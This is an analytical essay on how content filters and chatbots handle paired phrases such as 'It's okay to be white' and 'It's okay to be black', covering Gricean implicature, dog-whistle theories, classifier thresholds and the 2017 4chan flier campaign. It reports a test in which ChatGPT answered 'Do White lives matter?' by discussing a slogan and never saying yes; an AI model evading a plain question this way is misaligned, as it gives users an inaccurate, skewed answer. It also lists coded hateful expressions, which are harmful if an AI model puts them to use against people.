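# When the same words mean different things: how content filters and chatbots should judge paired phrases

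## How one wording can carry two meanings, and what a filter sees

Content moderation means deciding which posts stay up on an online platform and which come down. On large platforms, software and frontline reviewers following written rules make almost all of these decisions. The developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude must similarly decide, for each kind of request, whether the chatbot should write what the user asks for, discuss it, or decline.

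"It's okay to be white" and "It's okay to be black" are a minimal pair, two phrases that differ only in the group they name. Read literally, they make the same claim about different people. But activists have used "It's okay to be white" as a campaign slogan, and the other phrase has no comparable usage history, meaning the record of who has used a phrase, to whom and for what purpose. People can disagree about whether this difference justifies refusing one phrase and accepting the other. Those who want symmetric treatment, the same outcome for both phrases, will probably argue that a rule that changes with the group named favours some groups over others. Asymmetric treatment allows different outcomes, which its defenders justify by saying that similar words can do quite different things.

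### One string or two

Arguments about paired phrases often bring in a separate problem, which is that the same word can mean different things. One person shouts "queer" from a car, and another uses it to greet a friend. The word is identical, but the two uses have almost nothing else in common. Software that receives only the word must give both uses the same result. Better engineering can't change this, so someone has to supply information that the word doesn't contain.

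The two phrases in a minimal pair are different strings, so a filter can easily tell them apart using a list that contains one and omits the other. The remaining question is whether anyone should build that list.

A real case can involve both difficulties. Suppose a platform decides that the history of "It's okay to be white" justifies removing it. Some people who type those words will be quoting the slogan to criticise it, and others will never have heard of a campaign and will mean the words literally. Deciding how the two phrases compare doesn't resolve how to treat these users.

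### What the sentence means and what the speaker means

Most of the vocabulary for this comes from the philosopher Paul Grice (1913–1988). He distinguished sentence meaning, which a sentence has in its language no matter who says it, from speaker meaning, which is what a person means by saying it on a particular occasion (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Paul Grice*, 2005).

Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and Barb replies, "I have to work." She has told him that she isn't going, though she didn't mention the party. If Alan had asked what she was doing today, the same words would have conveyed that she was going to work. Both versions of the example come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*.

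An implicature is what a speaker conveys beyond the literal meaning of the words. Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975) explains how hearers work it out. They assume that the speaker is cooperating, which roughly means being truthful, clear, relevant and as informative as the exchange requires. Barb's reply looks irrelevant, but Alan has no reason to think she has stopped cooperating, and the reply is relevant if she believes that work will keep her from the party. She knows he can figure this out and does nothing to stop him, so she means that work will keep her from going.

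On Grice's account, the hearer reasons this way by using the conventional meaning of the words, the assumption of cooperation, the context, background knowledge, and the fact that both parties have all of this and know that they do. A filter that receives the text of a post has the words, whatever background knowledge its training supplied, and any context that happens to be in the text. It lacks the knowledge the two parties share, because it is not one of them. From Barb's four words alone, it cannot tell whether she is talking about the party or the office.

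A speaker can also cancel an implicature, as Barb could have done by adding that she might get away early. Grice allowed for cancelling by an added clause or by circumstances, where the setting makes it plain that the usual implication does not hold. Software can process an added clause, but its input usually doesn't include the setting.

Because Barb only implied that she was staying away, she could later deny having meant it. The same kind of denial protects someone who hints at something hateful, and it is the only defence for someone wrongly accused of hinting. The words alone often don't show which of the two is speaking.

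An implicature that at first depends on the occasion can become part of an expression's conventional meaning. Grice allowed for this but held that anyone who claims it in a particular case must give a special justification. That seems a good standard to apply to slogans. Anyone who refuses one phrase and accepts its twin because of their history is claiming that repeated use has given the words a meaning they now keep across occasions. This is an empirical claim, so it needs evidence about who uses the phrase, how often, and what hearers understand by it.

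### Four ways for words to carry something extra

Grice mentions two adults who talk obscurely in front of a child, so that the other adult will follow and the child will not. A dog whistle does something similar to a public audience. It is an expression with an ordinary meaning for most hearers and a second, often hostile, message for some. Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023), in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, give the example of "cosmopolitan", which means "worldly" to many people and "Jewish" to a few. The hidden message need not be hateful. Saul (2018), in *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language*, discusses George W. Bush's use of "wonder-working power" in his 2003 State of the Union speech. Most listeners heard filler, while fundamentalist Christians heard a favourite phrase of theirs for the power of Christ. Bush needed their votes, and he needed the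 votes of people whom open fundamentalism made nervous. (Some dog whistles, on Saul's view, work only while their targets fail to notice them, which fits badly with an account on which hearers work the message out.)

A slur is a word that demeans people for belonging to a group. Most theorists trace the offence to something in the word's meaning. Lepore (2024), in *Inflammatory Language*, instead traces it to the word's standard spelling or sound. Part of his evidence is that unrelated words that resemble a slur can also offend. One example is a Mandarin word for "that", which a speaker said in a language class after explaining what it was.

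Members of a group reclaim a slur that targets them when they use it to express pride or fellowship. "Queer" is the standard example. In *Reclamation and the Epistemic Objectionability of Slurs*, Valtonen (2025) follows the philosopher Robin Jeshion in describing how the word went from an insult to a positive label to the neutral term it is now. Philosophers disagree about whether reclamation changes a word's meaning. Either way, Valtonen holds, the group has the authority to use the word like this, so it matters who is speaking, to whom, and with what intention.

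A coded euphemism is an innocent-looking word that people substitute for another so that a filter or an outsider will not notice the topic. *You Can (Not) Say What You Want* (Steen, Yurechko and Klug, 2023) describes creators on TikTok who change or invent words so that the platform's software will not ban their videos. People also use dog whistles to get past software, but a euphemism, unlike a dog whistle, may be clear to every human who reads it.

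### How filters decide

The simplest filter compares each post with a list of banned words or patterns. It is fast, and anyone with the list can see why a post was removed. Because it matches spelling, it catches words that only look like a slur along with the slur itself, and a single asterisk in the middle of the slur may be enough to get past it. If Lepore is right about spelling and sound, this is more reasonable than it seems, because the lookalike can offend and the version with asterisks may not. But a list can't make an exception for a word used between friends, and if it includes a slogan, the filter also removes news reports that quote the slogan.

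The next kind is the trained classifier. People label a large collection of posts as, say, hateful or acceptable, and engineers fit a statistical model to the labels. The model then scores new text. Perspective API, the Google toxicity scorer that Mendelsohn and colleagues tested, returned a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that a reader would perceive the text as toxic. The number did not measure how bad the text was or what the writer intended, so a mild insult that everybody recognises could outscore a vicious remark that only a few people understand.

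A classifier's score has no effect until somebody picks a threshold, the score at or above which the system acts. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes how large platforms commonly sort posts by score or severity, so that software acts alone on some and human reviewers receive others. A phrase's history of use affects the classifier only indirectly, through the labelled examples used to train it. If most of the examples containing the phrase were hateful, the phrase will tend to raise the score of any post that contains it, even if nobody decided that it should. To change that effect, the platform has to collect new labels and retrain the model.

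More recently, developers have built language models that check whether a post breaks a written policy supplied as input. One of these, CoPE, has 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), which is small by current standards. Changing the policy changes the results without retraining. This matters a good deal for minimal pairs because the policy can explicitly include a phrase's usage history. For example, it can identify a phrase as a movement's slogan and exempt journalists and critics who quote it. Users can read that rule and object to it, which is hard to do with a statistical association.

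Chakrabarti and colleagues report that their own product matches or beats much larger models. They also acknowledge weaknesses in the general approach, citing research in which small changes to a prompt's phrasing led to inconsistent labels. The need for speed limits what any such model can take into account. They say that screening posts in real time requires an answer within 100 milliseconds, but claim only that their own model answers in under 200.

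All of these filters typically receive only the text, without information about the speaker, the audience or the thread, meaning the earlier messages to which a post replies. This is partly a choice, since a platform has the thread and knows which group a post appeared in. It could pass both to the filter, though this would take some time and money. It is harder to establish whether a speaker belongs to the group that a slur targets, because the platform would have to ask or guess.

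Sending the difficult posts to people helps less than one might expect. According to Chakrabarti and colleagues, frontline reviewers mostly aren't allowed to use their own judgement, because platforms want thousands of reviewers to reach the same result and so write their policies as black-and-white rules. A reviewer may understand that two friends are joking and still have to apply the rule about the word.

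### Counting the mistakes

A false positive is an acceptable text that the system wrongly flags. A false negative is a harmful text that it wrongly lets through. Suppose, with invented figures, that a platform receives 10,000 posts in an hour and that 100 of them are hateful under its rules. Its classifier might perform like this at two thresholds:

| Threshold | Hateful posts flagged | Hateful posts missed (false negatives) | Acceptable posts flagged (false positives) |
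|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 80 | 20 | 198 |
| 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 50 |

At a threshold of 0.7, the classifier wrongly flags only 2 per cent of the 9,900 acceptable posts. But that is 198 of the 278 posts it flags, or about 71 per cent. Hateful posts are so rare that even this small error rate produces more wrong flags than correct ones. Overall accuracy doesn't show this problem. The classifier judges 97.8 per cent of posts correctly, while a filter that never flagged anything would judge 99 per cent correctly.

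Raising the threshold to 0.9 removes most of the false positives but doubles the number of hateful posts that get through. The better setting depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The formula for weighing them belongs with the arguments about unequal treatment.

If 100 posts consist of the same reclaimed slur and nothing else, 60 from friends and 40 from abusers, all 100 get the same score. Wherever the platform sets the threshold, it either removes the 60 friendly posts or leaves up the 40 abusive ones.

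The threshold can also determine whether a filter treats both phrases in a minimal pair the same way. Suppose one phrase scores 0.75 and the other 0.30. At a threshold of 0.7, the system removes only the first, while at 0.9 it keeps both. An engineer who changes the threshold for unrelated reasons can therefore create or remove a difference in treatment, so a user who sees only one phrase removed cannot infer that anyone at the company chose that outcome.

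### Removing a post and refusing a request

By the time a platform removes a post, someone has already written it to an audience, perhaps in the middle of a conversation. Removing it wrongly silences that person and may count against their account, while wrongly leaving abuse up means its target will read it.

A chatbot refuses before any text exists. If the user wanted a one-line slogan, they can type it themselves, so a refusal barely inconveniences them and prevents almost nothing. But a user who gets a poem praising one group and a refusal for another may reasonably take this as the company's opinion of the second group. When the chatbot complies, its developer has supplied the words, and can supply a thousand variations as easily as one. A platform that hosts a bad post is in a somewhat different position, because it failed to catch what someone else wrote.

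Refusing to write something also differs from refusing to discuss it. A teacher who asks what "cosmopolitan" means in a certain kind of speech, or a moderator who wants a list of current euphemisms, needs the strings that a crude filter would block. These users don't need a chatbot to write propaganda, but if it won't explain propaganda, they miss the background knowledge that, on Grice's account, hearers need to understand what a speaker means.

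Because of these differences, a filter suited to one job may do the other badly. Chakrabarti and colleagues note that developers built some safety classifiers, including Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, specifically for use with chatbots, and that these may not suit the moderation of users' posts. Unlike a filter on a stream of posts, a chatbot can use the earlier turns of the conversation and, if the purpose is still unclear, ask the user about it. The user may lie, and the developer usually can't check.

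## "It's okay to be white" and "It's okay to be black"

In October 2017, users of 4chan, an anonymous discussion forum known for its pranks and its far-right members, planned a flier that read only "It's okay to be white" and put copies up on Halloween. Within a week, people had found them in at least seven American states and in Alberta, Canada.

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that monitors antisemitism and other extremism, collected the planners' own explanations in *From 4Chan, Another Trolling Campaign Emerges* (2017). The plan required a sentence that was harmless when read literally but that liberals and journalists would condemn as racist. One user predicted that "the next morning, the media goes completely berserk". The public would then conclude that journalists hate white people, the journalists would lose their credibility, and the right would gain recruits.

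People reacted as the 4chan users had hoped. The Forward's *How Tucker Carlson Boosted The Latest 'Alt-Right' Meme Campaign* reports that the users cheered when news programmes described the fliers as white supremacist. Carlson, then a Fox News presenter, asked his viewers whether the correct position was that it's not okay to be white. A website run by the white nationalist Richard Spencer called the campaign "genius in its simplicity".

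White supremacists also joined in. David Duke, a former Ku Klux Klan leader, promoted the campaign, and one 4chan user complained that he should have stayed out of it. ADL's *"It's Okay to Be White" Fliers Target Campuses Nationwide* records that somebody stuck fliers on a statue of Martin Luther King at a college in California. Others added the addresses of white supremacist websites to the fliers. ADL's hate symbol database entry, *It's Okay To Be White*, leaves open whether the original planners were white supremacists.

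The phrase "It's okay to be white" is older than the 2017 campaign. A white power band called Aggressive Force had used it as a song title by 2001, ADL had tracked white supremacist fliers with the phrase since 2005, and a Klan member used its initials as a hashtag in 2012. ADL concedes that it was far from the movement's most common slogan. This is fairly thin evidence for a sixteen-year period, and few people who saw a flier in 2017 can have known about this history. The evidence of hostile use is much stronger from October 2017 onwards.

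### A vote and a poll

On 15 October 2018, Pauline Hanson, the leader of Australia's far-right One Nation party, put the sentence to the Senate in a motion that also spoke of a "deplorable rise of anti-white racism and attacks on Western civilisation" (BBC's *'It's OK to be white' bill defeated in Australian Senate*). The Senate rejected the motion by 31 votes to 28, with government senators voting in favour. Richard Di Natale, the leader of the Greens, objected that the slogan had a long history among white supremacists (SBS's *Coalition senators backed Hanson's 'okay to be white' motion by mistake* (2018)). Hanson tweeted afterwards that the Senate apparently didn't think it was okay to be white (The New Daily's *Pauline Hanson says 'It's OK to be white'* (2018)). Senators could only vote yes or no, so they could not accept the sentence and reject the rest of the motion.

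The government changed its mind within a day. The Attorney-General, Christian Porter, blamed his own office for the advice that senators had followed, and the Prime Minister called their support "regrettable", according to InDaily's *Libs blame staff blunder for "it's OK to be white" support* (2018). In a second vote, every senator present opposed the motion (The New Daily's *Government remedies 'It's OK to be white' vote* (2018)). One Nation's senators stayed away. The government had changed its view of what a vote for the sentence would convey, though nobody suggested that the sentence itself had become false.

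In February 2023, the American pollster Rasmussen Reports asked 1,000 adults whether they agreed with the statement "It's okay to be white", and 72 per cent did. Of the 130 Black respondents, 53 per cent agreed, 26 per cent disagreed and 21 per cent were not sure. Scott Adams, who drew the comic strip *Dilbert*, concluded that Black Americans were "a hate group" and urged white people to get away from them, and hundreds of newspapers dropped the strip. *Why it's not OK for a poll to ask* (Iati and Clement) reports that Rasmussen's head pollster had called the question "simple" and "uncontroversial".

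The figures can't support Adams's conclusion. The 3-point margin of error in Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2023) applies to the whole sample. For the 130 black respondents it is nearly 9 points, and the 26 per cent who disagreed were about 34 people. An opinion piece on the site Common Dreams points out that 20 per cent of white respondents didn't agree either, and hatred of white people seems an unlikely reason for that. The survey's only other statement was "Black people can be racist, too", so there are no answers on "It's OK to be black" for comparison.

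In *How Do Black Americans Really Feel about the Phrase*, Hartman, Robinson and colleagues surveyed 1,000 Black Americans and asked them to explain their answers to Rasmussen's question. Many found the question confusing or hesitated to endorse a political slogan. Their explanations are useful evidence that some people hear a slogan in the sentence, while others hear an ordinary statement and wonder why anyone would ask about it.

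### What affirming the obvious suggests

If a colleague mentions that the accountant was sober today, people will wonder about other days. Grice's account explains why, and the same reasoning applies to both sentences in the pair:

1. The speaker says that it's okay to belong to some group.
2. Taken literally, almost everyone in the audience already accepts this, so the statement tells them nothing new.
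3. A cooperative speaker tries to be informative, so there must be some reason to bring it up.
4. The obvious reason is that somebody denies it, or treats members of the group as if it were false.
5. The speaker knows that the audience can work this out and does nothing to stop them.

The speaker therefore implies that some people think it is not okay to be black, or not okay to be white, and that these people matter enough to need an answer. The speaker could cancel this implicature by adding that hardly anyone disagrees, but a flier with only five words on it doesn't add that.

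American law treated being black as grounds for slavery and later for segregation, so a person who says "It's okay to be black" is answering a well-known denial. "It's okay to be white" implies that white people now face a similar denial, which is a disputed political claim. Pew Research Center (2023) found in April that 60 per cent of American adults thought being white helps people, while 16 per cent of all adults and 19 per cent of white adults thought it hurts them. Hanson made the implied denial explicit when she told the Senate that the sentence "should go without saying" but that she suspected "many members in this place would struggle to say it".

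None of this depends on the history of either phrase. The implicature would have been there even if the 4chan users had been the first people to write the sentence. I think this makes the implicature a poor basis for a filter's decisions. A company that refuses the phrase because of what it implies is suppressing a political claim that the company considers false, and roughly one American adult in six believes something close to it. A company that relies on the usage history can at least check who has used the phrase without first deciding whether white people face hostility.

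### "Lives matter" and "pride"

"Black lives matter" also states something obvious to suggest that people are neglecting it. Slate's *How Did "All Lives Matter" Come to Oppose "Black Lives Matter"?* (2016) distinguishes two senses of "matter". In one, a life matters if people ought to care about it, and in the other, it matters if they do care. Supporters of the slogan believe that people don't care enough about black lives, so they say that people ought to.

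The reply "All lives matter" doesn't contradict "Black lives matter", because if all lives matter, black lives do. Considering what question each slogan answers helps explain how it became a reply. Linguists use the term "question under discussion" for the issue people in a conversation are trying to settle at a given moment. Stanford ALPS Lab's *A linguistic perspective* (2020) uses the example of ordering a pizza. When someone asks whether you want pepperoni, you don't list the sauce and the cheese, because everyone takes those for granted.

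"Black lives matter" fully answers the question "Do black lives matter?" and implies nothing about anyone else. As an answer to "Which lives matter?", it would be a partial list, and a hearer might conclude that the speaker had left out other lives on purpose. "All lives matter" works as a correction only if that second question was the one under discussion. Some counter-protesters have crossed out "Black" on their signs and written "all" in its place, which treats the original slogan as a wrong answer to a question its users weren't asking. People who reply this way are refuting a claim the first speaker didn't make, that only black lives matter.

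A person who says "All lives matter" may do this without meaning to. The Slate writer saw the phrase on signs carried by supporters at an early Black Lives Matter protest, before it became the opposing slogan. The same sign would have conveyed something else a few years later, so a phrase's history can matter even when the speaker's attitude stays the same.

The 4chan flier can be read as an answer to "Is it okay to be white?", which makes it a reassurance, or to "Who is it okay to be?", which may suggest that only being white is okay. One 4chan user warned the others that non-white people would take the flier to mean that it is "only okay to be white". "It's okay to be black" could in principle also be read as excluding everyone else, but few people would read it that way, because hardly anyone needs to be told that being white is okay too.

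"White lives matter" has less history of innocent use, since it became known as a retort to "Black lives matter". "White pride" differs from both phrases because it isn't a truism. It expresses an attitude to being white that a person can decline to share without denying anything obvious, so it is much weaker bait. Someone who refuses "white pride" and accepts "black pride" still has to defend the difference, but they haven't been tricked into appearing to say that white people are unacceptable.

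For *ChatGPT and Anti-White Bias*, Wroblewski (2023) asked ChatGPT questions based on these phrases in April 2023, changing only the group. The chatbot said it was "absolutely okay" to be Black, Asian or Latino. It said it was okay to be white, without the "absolutely", and added remarks about privilege. It called "White Pride" controversial because extremists had adopted the phrase, but gave nearly identical approving answers to the other three versions. When asked "Do White lives matter?", it criticized the slogan "White Lives Matter" and acknowledged that all human lives have value, but never directly said yes.

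Wroblewski argues from an openly partisan position, and his method is weak. He recorded only the first answer to each question, and he asked about all four groups in a single chat, always putting white people last, so the earlier answers could have influenced the final one. But the answer about white lives still seems to be a real mistake. The user asked about people, and the chatbot answered a question about a slogan, changing the question in much the same way as "All lives matter" does. The chatbot had good reason to mention the slogan because of how it has been used, but it should still have answered yes.

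### How past uses could matter to a new one

Earlier uses of a phrase can affect later ones most simply by making hostility part of the phrase's conventional meaning. *Dogwhistles, Trust and Ideology* (McCready 2020) offers a test for this. If a speaker uses a slur for Germans and someone asks what they have against Germans, "Nothing, why do you ask?" is an incoherent reply. The same reply is fine if the speaker mentions that somebody is "on welfare" and is asked what they have against social programmes, although "welfare" is a well-known dog whistle in American politics.

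"It's okay to be white" works like "welfare". A person who says it and then denies any ill will towards other groups might be lying, but they aren't contradicting themselves. Someone who has never heard of 4chan can also understand the sentence perfectly. So the phrase's history has not changed its conventional meaning, and anyone who defends treating the two phrases differently needs another reason why that history matters. Theories of dog whistles differ on what that reason could be.

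#### Intentions and effects

In *The definition and typological model of a dogwhistle*, Witten counts a message as a dog whistle only if someone designed its coded meaning, consciously or not. The Halloween fliers fit this definition because other 4chan users recognised a prank and passers-by didn't. A teenager who posts the sentence because they feel accused of something isn't dog whistling. On this definition, the sentence's history is only evidence of what a speaker probably intended.

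Saul allows for dog whistles that nobody intends. She divides dog whistles into overt ones, which send a message for insiders to recognise, and covert ones, which influence people who don't notice them. (*Dogwhistles* (Oxford University Press, 2024) uses her newer names, "overt code" and "covert effect".) A white supremacist who posts "It's okay to be white" for others in the movement to recognise is using an overt code. Evidence for covert effects has to come from experiments. In one that Saul describes, researchers asked people whether the government should spend money on prisons or on antipoverty programmes. The answers were strongly related to people's racial attitudes when the question mentioned violent "inner city" criminals, but unrelated to them when it mentioned only violent criminals. Without a similar experiment on "It's okay to be white", the claim that it works covertly is a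 guess.

It also doesn't look like a covert dog whistle. Saul's main example of one is a 1988 campaign advertisement for George H. W. Bush that showed a photograph of Willie Horton, a Black convict who had committed violent crimes while on leave from prison. Seeing the advertisement made racially resentful voters more likely to favour Bush, but this effect declined after Jesse Jackson called the advertisement racist. The 4chan campaign, by contrast, was supposed to get stronger when people called it racist.

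Either kind can be unintentional. Saul defines an unintentional dog whistle as the unwitting use of words that would be a dog whistle if used on purpose, provided that it has the same effect. She imagines a left-wing candidate whose opponent keeps condemning *Dred Scott*, the 1857 decision that no Black person could be an American citizen. Conservatives mention the case to signal opposition to abortion. The left-wing candidate doesn't know this, worries about seeming to favour slavery, and condemns the decision too, sending the signal by mistake. This is rather like our case, because condemning *Dred Scott* also expresses a view that everyone already holds. A sincere person who says "It's okay to be white" could send a signal in the same way, but only if somebody in the audience receives it. The phrase's history therefore matters through its effect on that audience.

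Saul calls journalists who repeated the Horton advertisement while discussing it "amplifier" dog whistlers, meaning that they spread the message without being responsible for the original. The news programmes that displayed the fliers did something similar.

#### What hearers already believe

Khoo (2017), in *Code words in political discourse*, denies that code words carry any hidden meaning. A politician says that food stamps will mainly help people in the inner city. Some hearers already believe that the inner city is mostly poor and Black, so they infer that food stamps will mainly help poor Black people. The politician need not have intended this or even thought of it. The general form is:

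- Statement: *x* is C.
- Existing belief: whatever is C is also R.
- Inference: *x* is R.

A reader's existing belief can be about the words themselves. A reader who believes that only white supremacists print "It's okay to be white" on fliers will infer that a white supremacist printed a flier they see with those words. Another reader of the same flier, who believes that schools and newspapers disparage white people, may infer that somebody is standing up to those institutions.

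McCready objects that on this account any phrase with the same literal meaning should have the same effect, but "downtown neighborhoods" doesn't have the effect of "inner city". Khoo responds that people can believe something about a place when they think of it under one description but not another. The objection matters less for the slogan, because the relevant beliefs are about its wording. "There's nothing wrong with being white" means nearly the same thing as "It's okay to be white" but reminds few people of 4chan.

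If Khoo is right, a phrase's real history matters only because it gave people certain beliefs, and a false rumour that gave them the same beliefs would have the same effect. This more or less happened with the "OK" hand gesture. In 2017, 4chan users also spread a hoax that it was a white supremacist sign. ADL's *No, the OK Gesture Is Not a Hate Symbol* describes how the reaction to the hoax became so widespread that people on the far right, including some well-known white supremacists, then started to make the gesture on purpose.

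#### What the phrase suggests about the speaker

Henderson and McCready, in *Signaling without Saying*, think that a dog whistle mainly conveys something about who is speaking. In McCready's presentation of the theory, hearers try to identify the speaker's persona, meaning the kind of person the speaker is presenting themselves as. They start with an estimate of how common each persona is, and update it according to how likely someone with that persona would be to use the phrase:

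P(persona | phrase) ∝ P(persona) × P(phrase | persona)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". In an example with invented numbers, a hearer thinks that 2 per cent of possible speakers are white nationalists. She knows the slogan's history, and estimates that a white nationalist would use it in this setting 30 per cent of the time and anyone else 1 per cent of the time. The products are 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.006 for white nationalists and 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098 for everyone else. After hearing the phrase, she should put the probability that the speaker is a white nationalist at 0.006 / (0.006 + 0.0098), or about 38 per cent.

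A second hearer does not know about the campaign and thinks everyone is equally likely to say the phrase, so his estimate stays at 2 per cent. The first hearer has much better grounds for suspicion, but she should still think the speaker is probably not a white nationalist.

The informed hearer's estimate depends heavily on the setting. Suppose a child asks her parents whether it's bad to be white, and 20 per cent of ordinary parents would answer with the exact words "It's okay to be white". The estimate is then about 3 per cent. The hearer has no reason to think that any hostile group uses "It's okay to be black" more than other people do, so that phrase gives her no evidence of hostility in either setting.

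On this account, the signal depends on who uses the phrase now, so it would fade if enough ordinary people took the phrase up, whatever happened in 2017. Speakers also consider their audience. A dog whistle works when sympathisers recognise the persona and opponents don't, so it should become less useful once everyone has read about it. *The utility of (political) dogwhistles* accordingly describes a "life cycle" in which a phrase's usefulness and deniability change. The 4chan planners instead wanted opponents to recognise something hostile and a third group, the general public, to see nothing hostile.

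#### An established practice

Quaranto's theory, in *Dog Whistles, Covertly Coded Speech, and the Practices that Enable Them*, gives history the most weight. Quaranto argues that coded speech requires two practices of using the same expression. All competent speakers know one, only some people know the other, and both make sense in at least some of the same contexts. When a speaker uses the expression in such a context before a mixed audience, those who know the narrower practice receive its message. The speaker's intention is neither necessary nor always sufficient. Donald Trump could use "law and order" as a racial code because Richard Nixon and others had used it that way before.

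This gives the clearest argument for treating the two phrases differently. Of the two, only "It's okay to be white" is used in a narrow practice as well as the ordinary one. A sincere speaker can't opt out of the narrow practice, just as not knowing a word's usual meaning doesn't stop the word from having it.

However, Quaranto doesn't try to explain how dog whistles are first coined, so it is unclear whether the first Halloween fliers continued a practice that consisted of a song, a hashtag and some earlier fliers, or began a new one. The narrow practice also has to be available in the context. Quaranto gives the example of constitutional scholars discussing "states' rights", where the phrase's racist use may not arise. The same is presumably true of a parent comforting a child. So even the theory most favourable to asymmetric treatment doesn't support a rule that covers every use of the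 sentence.

### Should people take the sentence at its word?

The first argument for affirming "It's okay to be white" is that it's true. Anyone who won't affirm a true and harmless sentence appears to deny it, and most of the people who feel insulted will have had nothing to do with 4chan. According to Rasmussen figures quoted by the conservative site Townhall, 51 per cent of Democrats and 73 per cent of Republicans strongly agreed with the statement. It isn't plausible that they were all signalling to white supremacists. When the fliers reached Washington State University, the director of its equity and diversity office called the message nonthreatening and added that it's also okay to be African-American, Latino or gay.

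Intentions are also hard to judge from outside. Saul gives the example of Jeremy Corbyn, later the leader of Britain's Labour Party, who in 2012 defended a mural that contained antisemitic imagery. She first thought that he must have noticed the imagery, but became unsure when many of her own friends couldn't see it even after she pointed it out. ADL's *It's Okay To Be White* includes a warning that symbols in the database may be significant to people who are not extreme or racist. Quillette's *Whistling in the Dark* (2023) calls the search for dog whistles "a desperate rearguard strategy to maintain a moral high ground". That is too sweeping, given the experiments on "inner city", but an accusation that no denial can answer deserves suspicion.

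A university that calls the police about a flier gives the campaign's planners the condemnation they wanted. A chatbot that refuses to write the sentence does the same, and it can do so thousands of times a day, with users able to screenshot each refusal. If hostile groups can make a phrase unusable by adopting it, they can do this to any phrase. Followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory adopted "Save the Children", the name of a charity.

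Henderson and McCready's model suggests that filtering can do further harm by making the phrase a more reliable sign of white nationalism. If filters and social pressure persuade most sincere people to stop using it, white nationalists will make up a larger share of those who continue. That change then seems to justify the filter. The "OK" gesture shows that a public reaction can help create the usage people were worried about.

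The reply to this is that people who react to the slogan can be right even if the campaign was designed to trap them. ADL argues that the campaign depended on keeping the slogan separate from racism. White supremacists had used it before 2017 and promoted it immediately afterwards, so a student who finds an anonymous flier on a school door and suspects a racist motive isn't overreacting. Ignoring the fliers can also do harm, since some of them direct readers to white supremacist websites. Sincere speakers lose very little by avoiding this wording, because they can say that nobody should feel ashamed of being white and be better understood.

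I find the reply convincing about anonymous fliers and much less convincing about the sentence in general. It shows that readers can be justified in their suspicion, but not that a company is justified in a ban. The provocation also works only against someone who declines to affirm the literal statement, because the refusal can then be used as evidence that they hate white people. A chatbot, unlike the Australian senators, can give more than a yes or a no. If a user asks whether it's okay to be white, it can say yes without a lecture, and explain the 4chan campaign if the user asks about the slogan.

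How a chatbot should handle a request to write something depends more on the details. A line of dialogue or a lesson about propaganda has little in common with the campaign, but a chatbot could reasonably decline to write fifty unsigned fliers to put up around a school at night, or ask what they are for. It should not decline merely because the user typed the phrase.

A platform that removes every post containing "It's okay to be white" would remove posts by some white supremacists and by other people. Nobody in this literature has measured the proportions, so the number of wrongful removals is unknown. Posts that also link to a neo-Nazi website are easier to judge, because the platform can remove them for the link without needing a policy on the sentence itself.

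## "Cosmopolitan": can software tell a coded use from an ordinary one?

A platform that wants to remove only the hostile uses of an expression has to tell them apart from the innocent ones. In 2019 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, said it was time "we ended the cosmopolitan experiment". Mendelsohn and colleagues shorten this to "we need to end the cosmopolitan experiment", which can be a complaint about worldly, well-travelled people or an attack on Jews.

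A longer extract from Hawley's speech fits both readings of "cosmopolitan" as well as the short one does. He accused the cosmopolitan elite of despising the attachments that used to unite Americans, such as place, national feeling and religious faith. This is an ordinary conservative complaint about a social class, but it also resembles an old accusation that Jews have no loyalty to the country they live in. A post about a cosmopolitan cocktail is much easier to classify, so any figure for how well software does this job depends on how many test examples resemble the cocktail post and how many resemble the speech.

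Researchers disagree about the coded meaning of "cosmopolitan". Mendelsohn and colleagues define it as "Jewish". In *Making FETCH! Happen*, Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024) describe the coded use as a way to denigrate "a multicultural and intellectual society", although they took their list of dog whistles from Mendelsohn's team.

### A list of 340 expressions

That list is a glossary of 340 dog whistles with more than 1,000 variant forms. Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled it from academic papers, news reports, blogs and wikis. Each entry gives the covert meaning, the kind of person who uses the expression, and at least one real example with its context. Most entries come from the United States, and the racist, antisemitic and transphobic categories have more than 70 entries each.

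The glossary helps moderators who don't recognize an expression, but it would make a bad blocklist. It includes "bankers" and "the Federal Reserve", and its compilers warn that people mainly use both without antisemitic connotations. *How Do People Challenge Racial Stereotypes Online?* (2026), a study of Reddit, drew on the glossary for a list of race-related words that includes "urban", "ghetto" and "thug". Researchers can sort the results afterwards, but a filter that deleted every post containing "urban" would mostly remove posts about cities.

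Some entries originated with the groups they are now used against. "Goy" is a Yiddish word for a non-Jew that antisemites now use to signal to each other, and "baby mama" comes from African American English. A blocklist containing these words would penalise Jewish and Black speakers for using their own vocabulary.

The compilers are also outsiders to nearly all the groups whose language they recorded, and those groups have no reason to help them. Their glossary therefore contains what outsiders have already noticed, and it goes out of date. Mendelsohn and colleagues traced who said "Willie Horton" in Congress, scoring speakers from liberal to conservative by their voting records. In 1988, the year of the Bush advertisement, these speakers were extremely conservative on average, but use of the name quickly shifted towards more liberal speakers after critics attacked the advertisement. A filter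 set to flag the name in 1988 might soon have been catching mostly people who objected to the advertisement.

### Explaining a code word

Software that can't explain a code word is unlikely to recognise it in use. Mendelsohn and colleagues tested whether GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, could explain the glossary's expressions, using 480 forms of them in 12 differently worded prompts. One author read all 5,760 answers. The model gave the covert meaning in 8.5 per cent of them when the prompt contained no help, and in 54.3 per cent when the prompt defined "dog whistle" and asked what the expression "secretly" means. Across all prompts, it did better on expressions from mainstream politics (56.0 per cent) than on internet slang (29.4 per cent).

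These figures are out of date, but the test's design still matters. Including the word "secretly" in a prompt reveals that the term has a hidden meaning, so the answer "Jewish" doesn't show that the model would recognize an ordinary use of "cosmopolitan", such as the cocktail. The same team tried GPT-4 on a handful of real examples. GPT-4 explained "cosmopolitan" and "inner city" correctly but failed on "did you see Kyle?", which sounds like "Sieg Heil". Every example contained a dog whistle, and the prompt asked the model to identify it.

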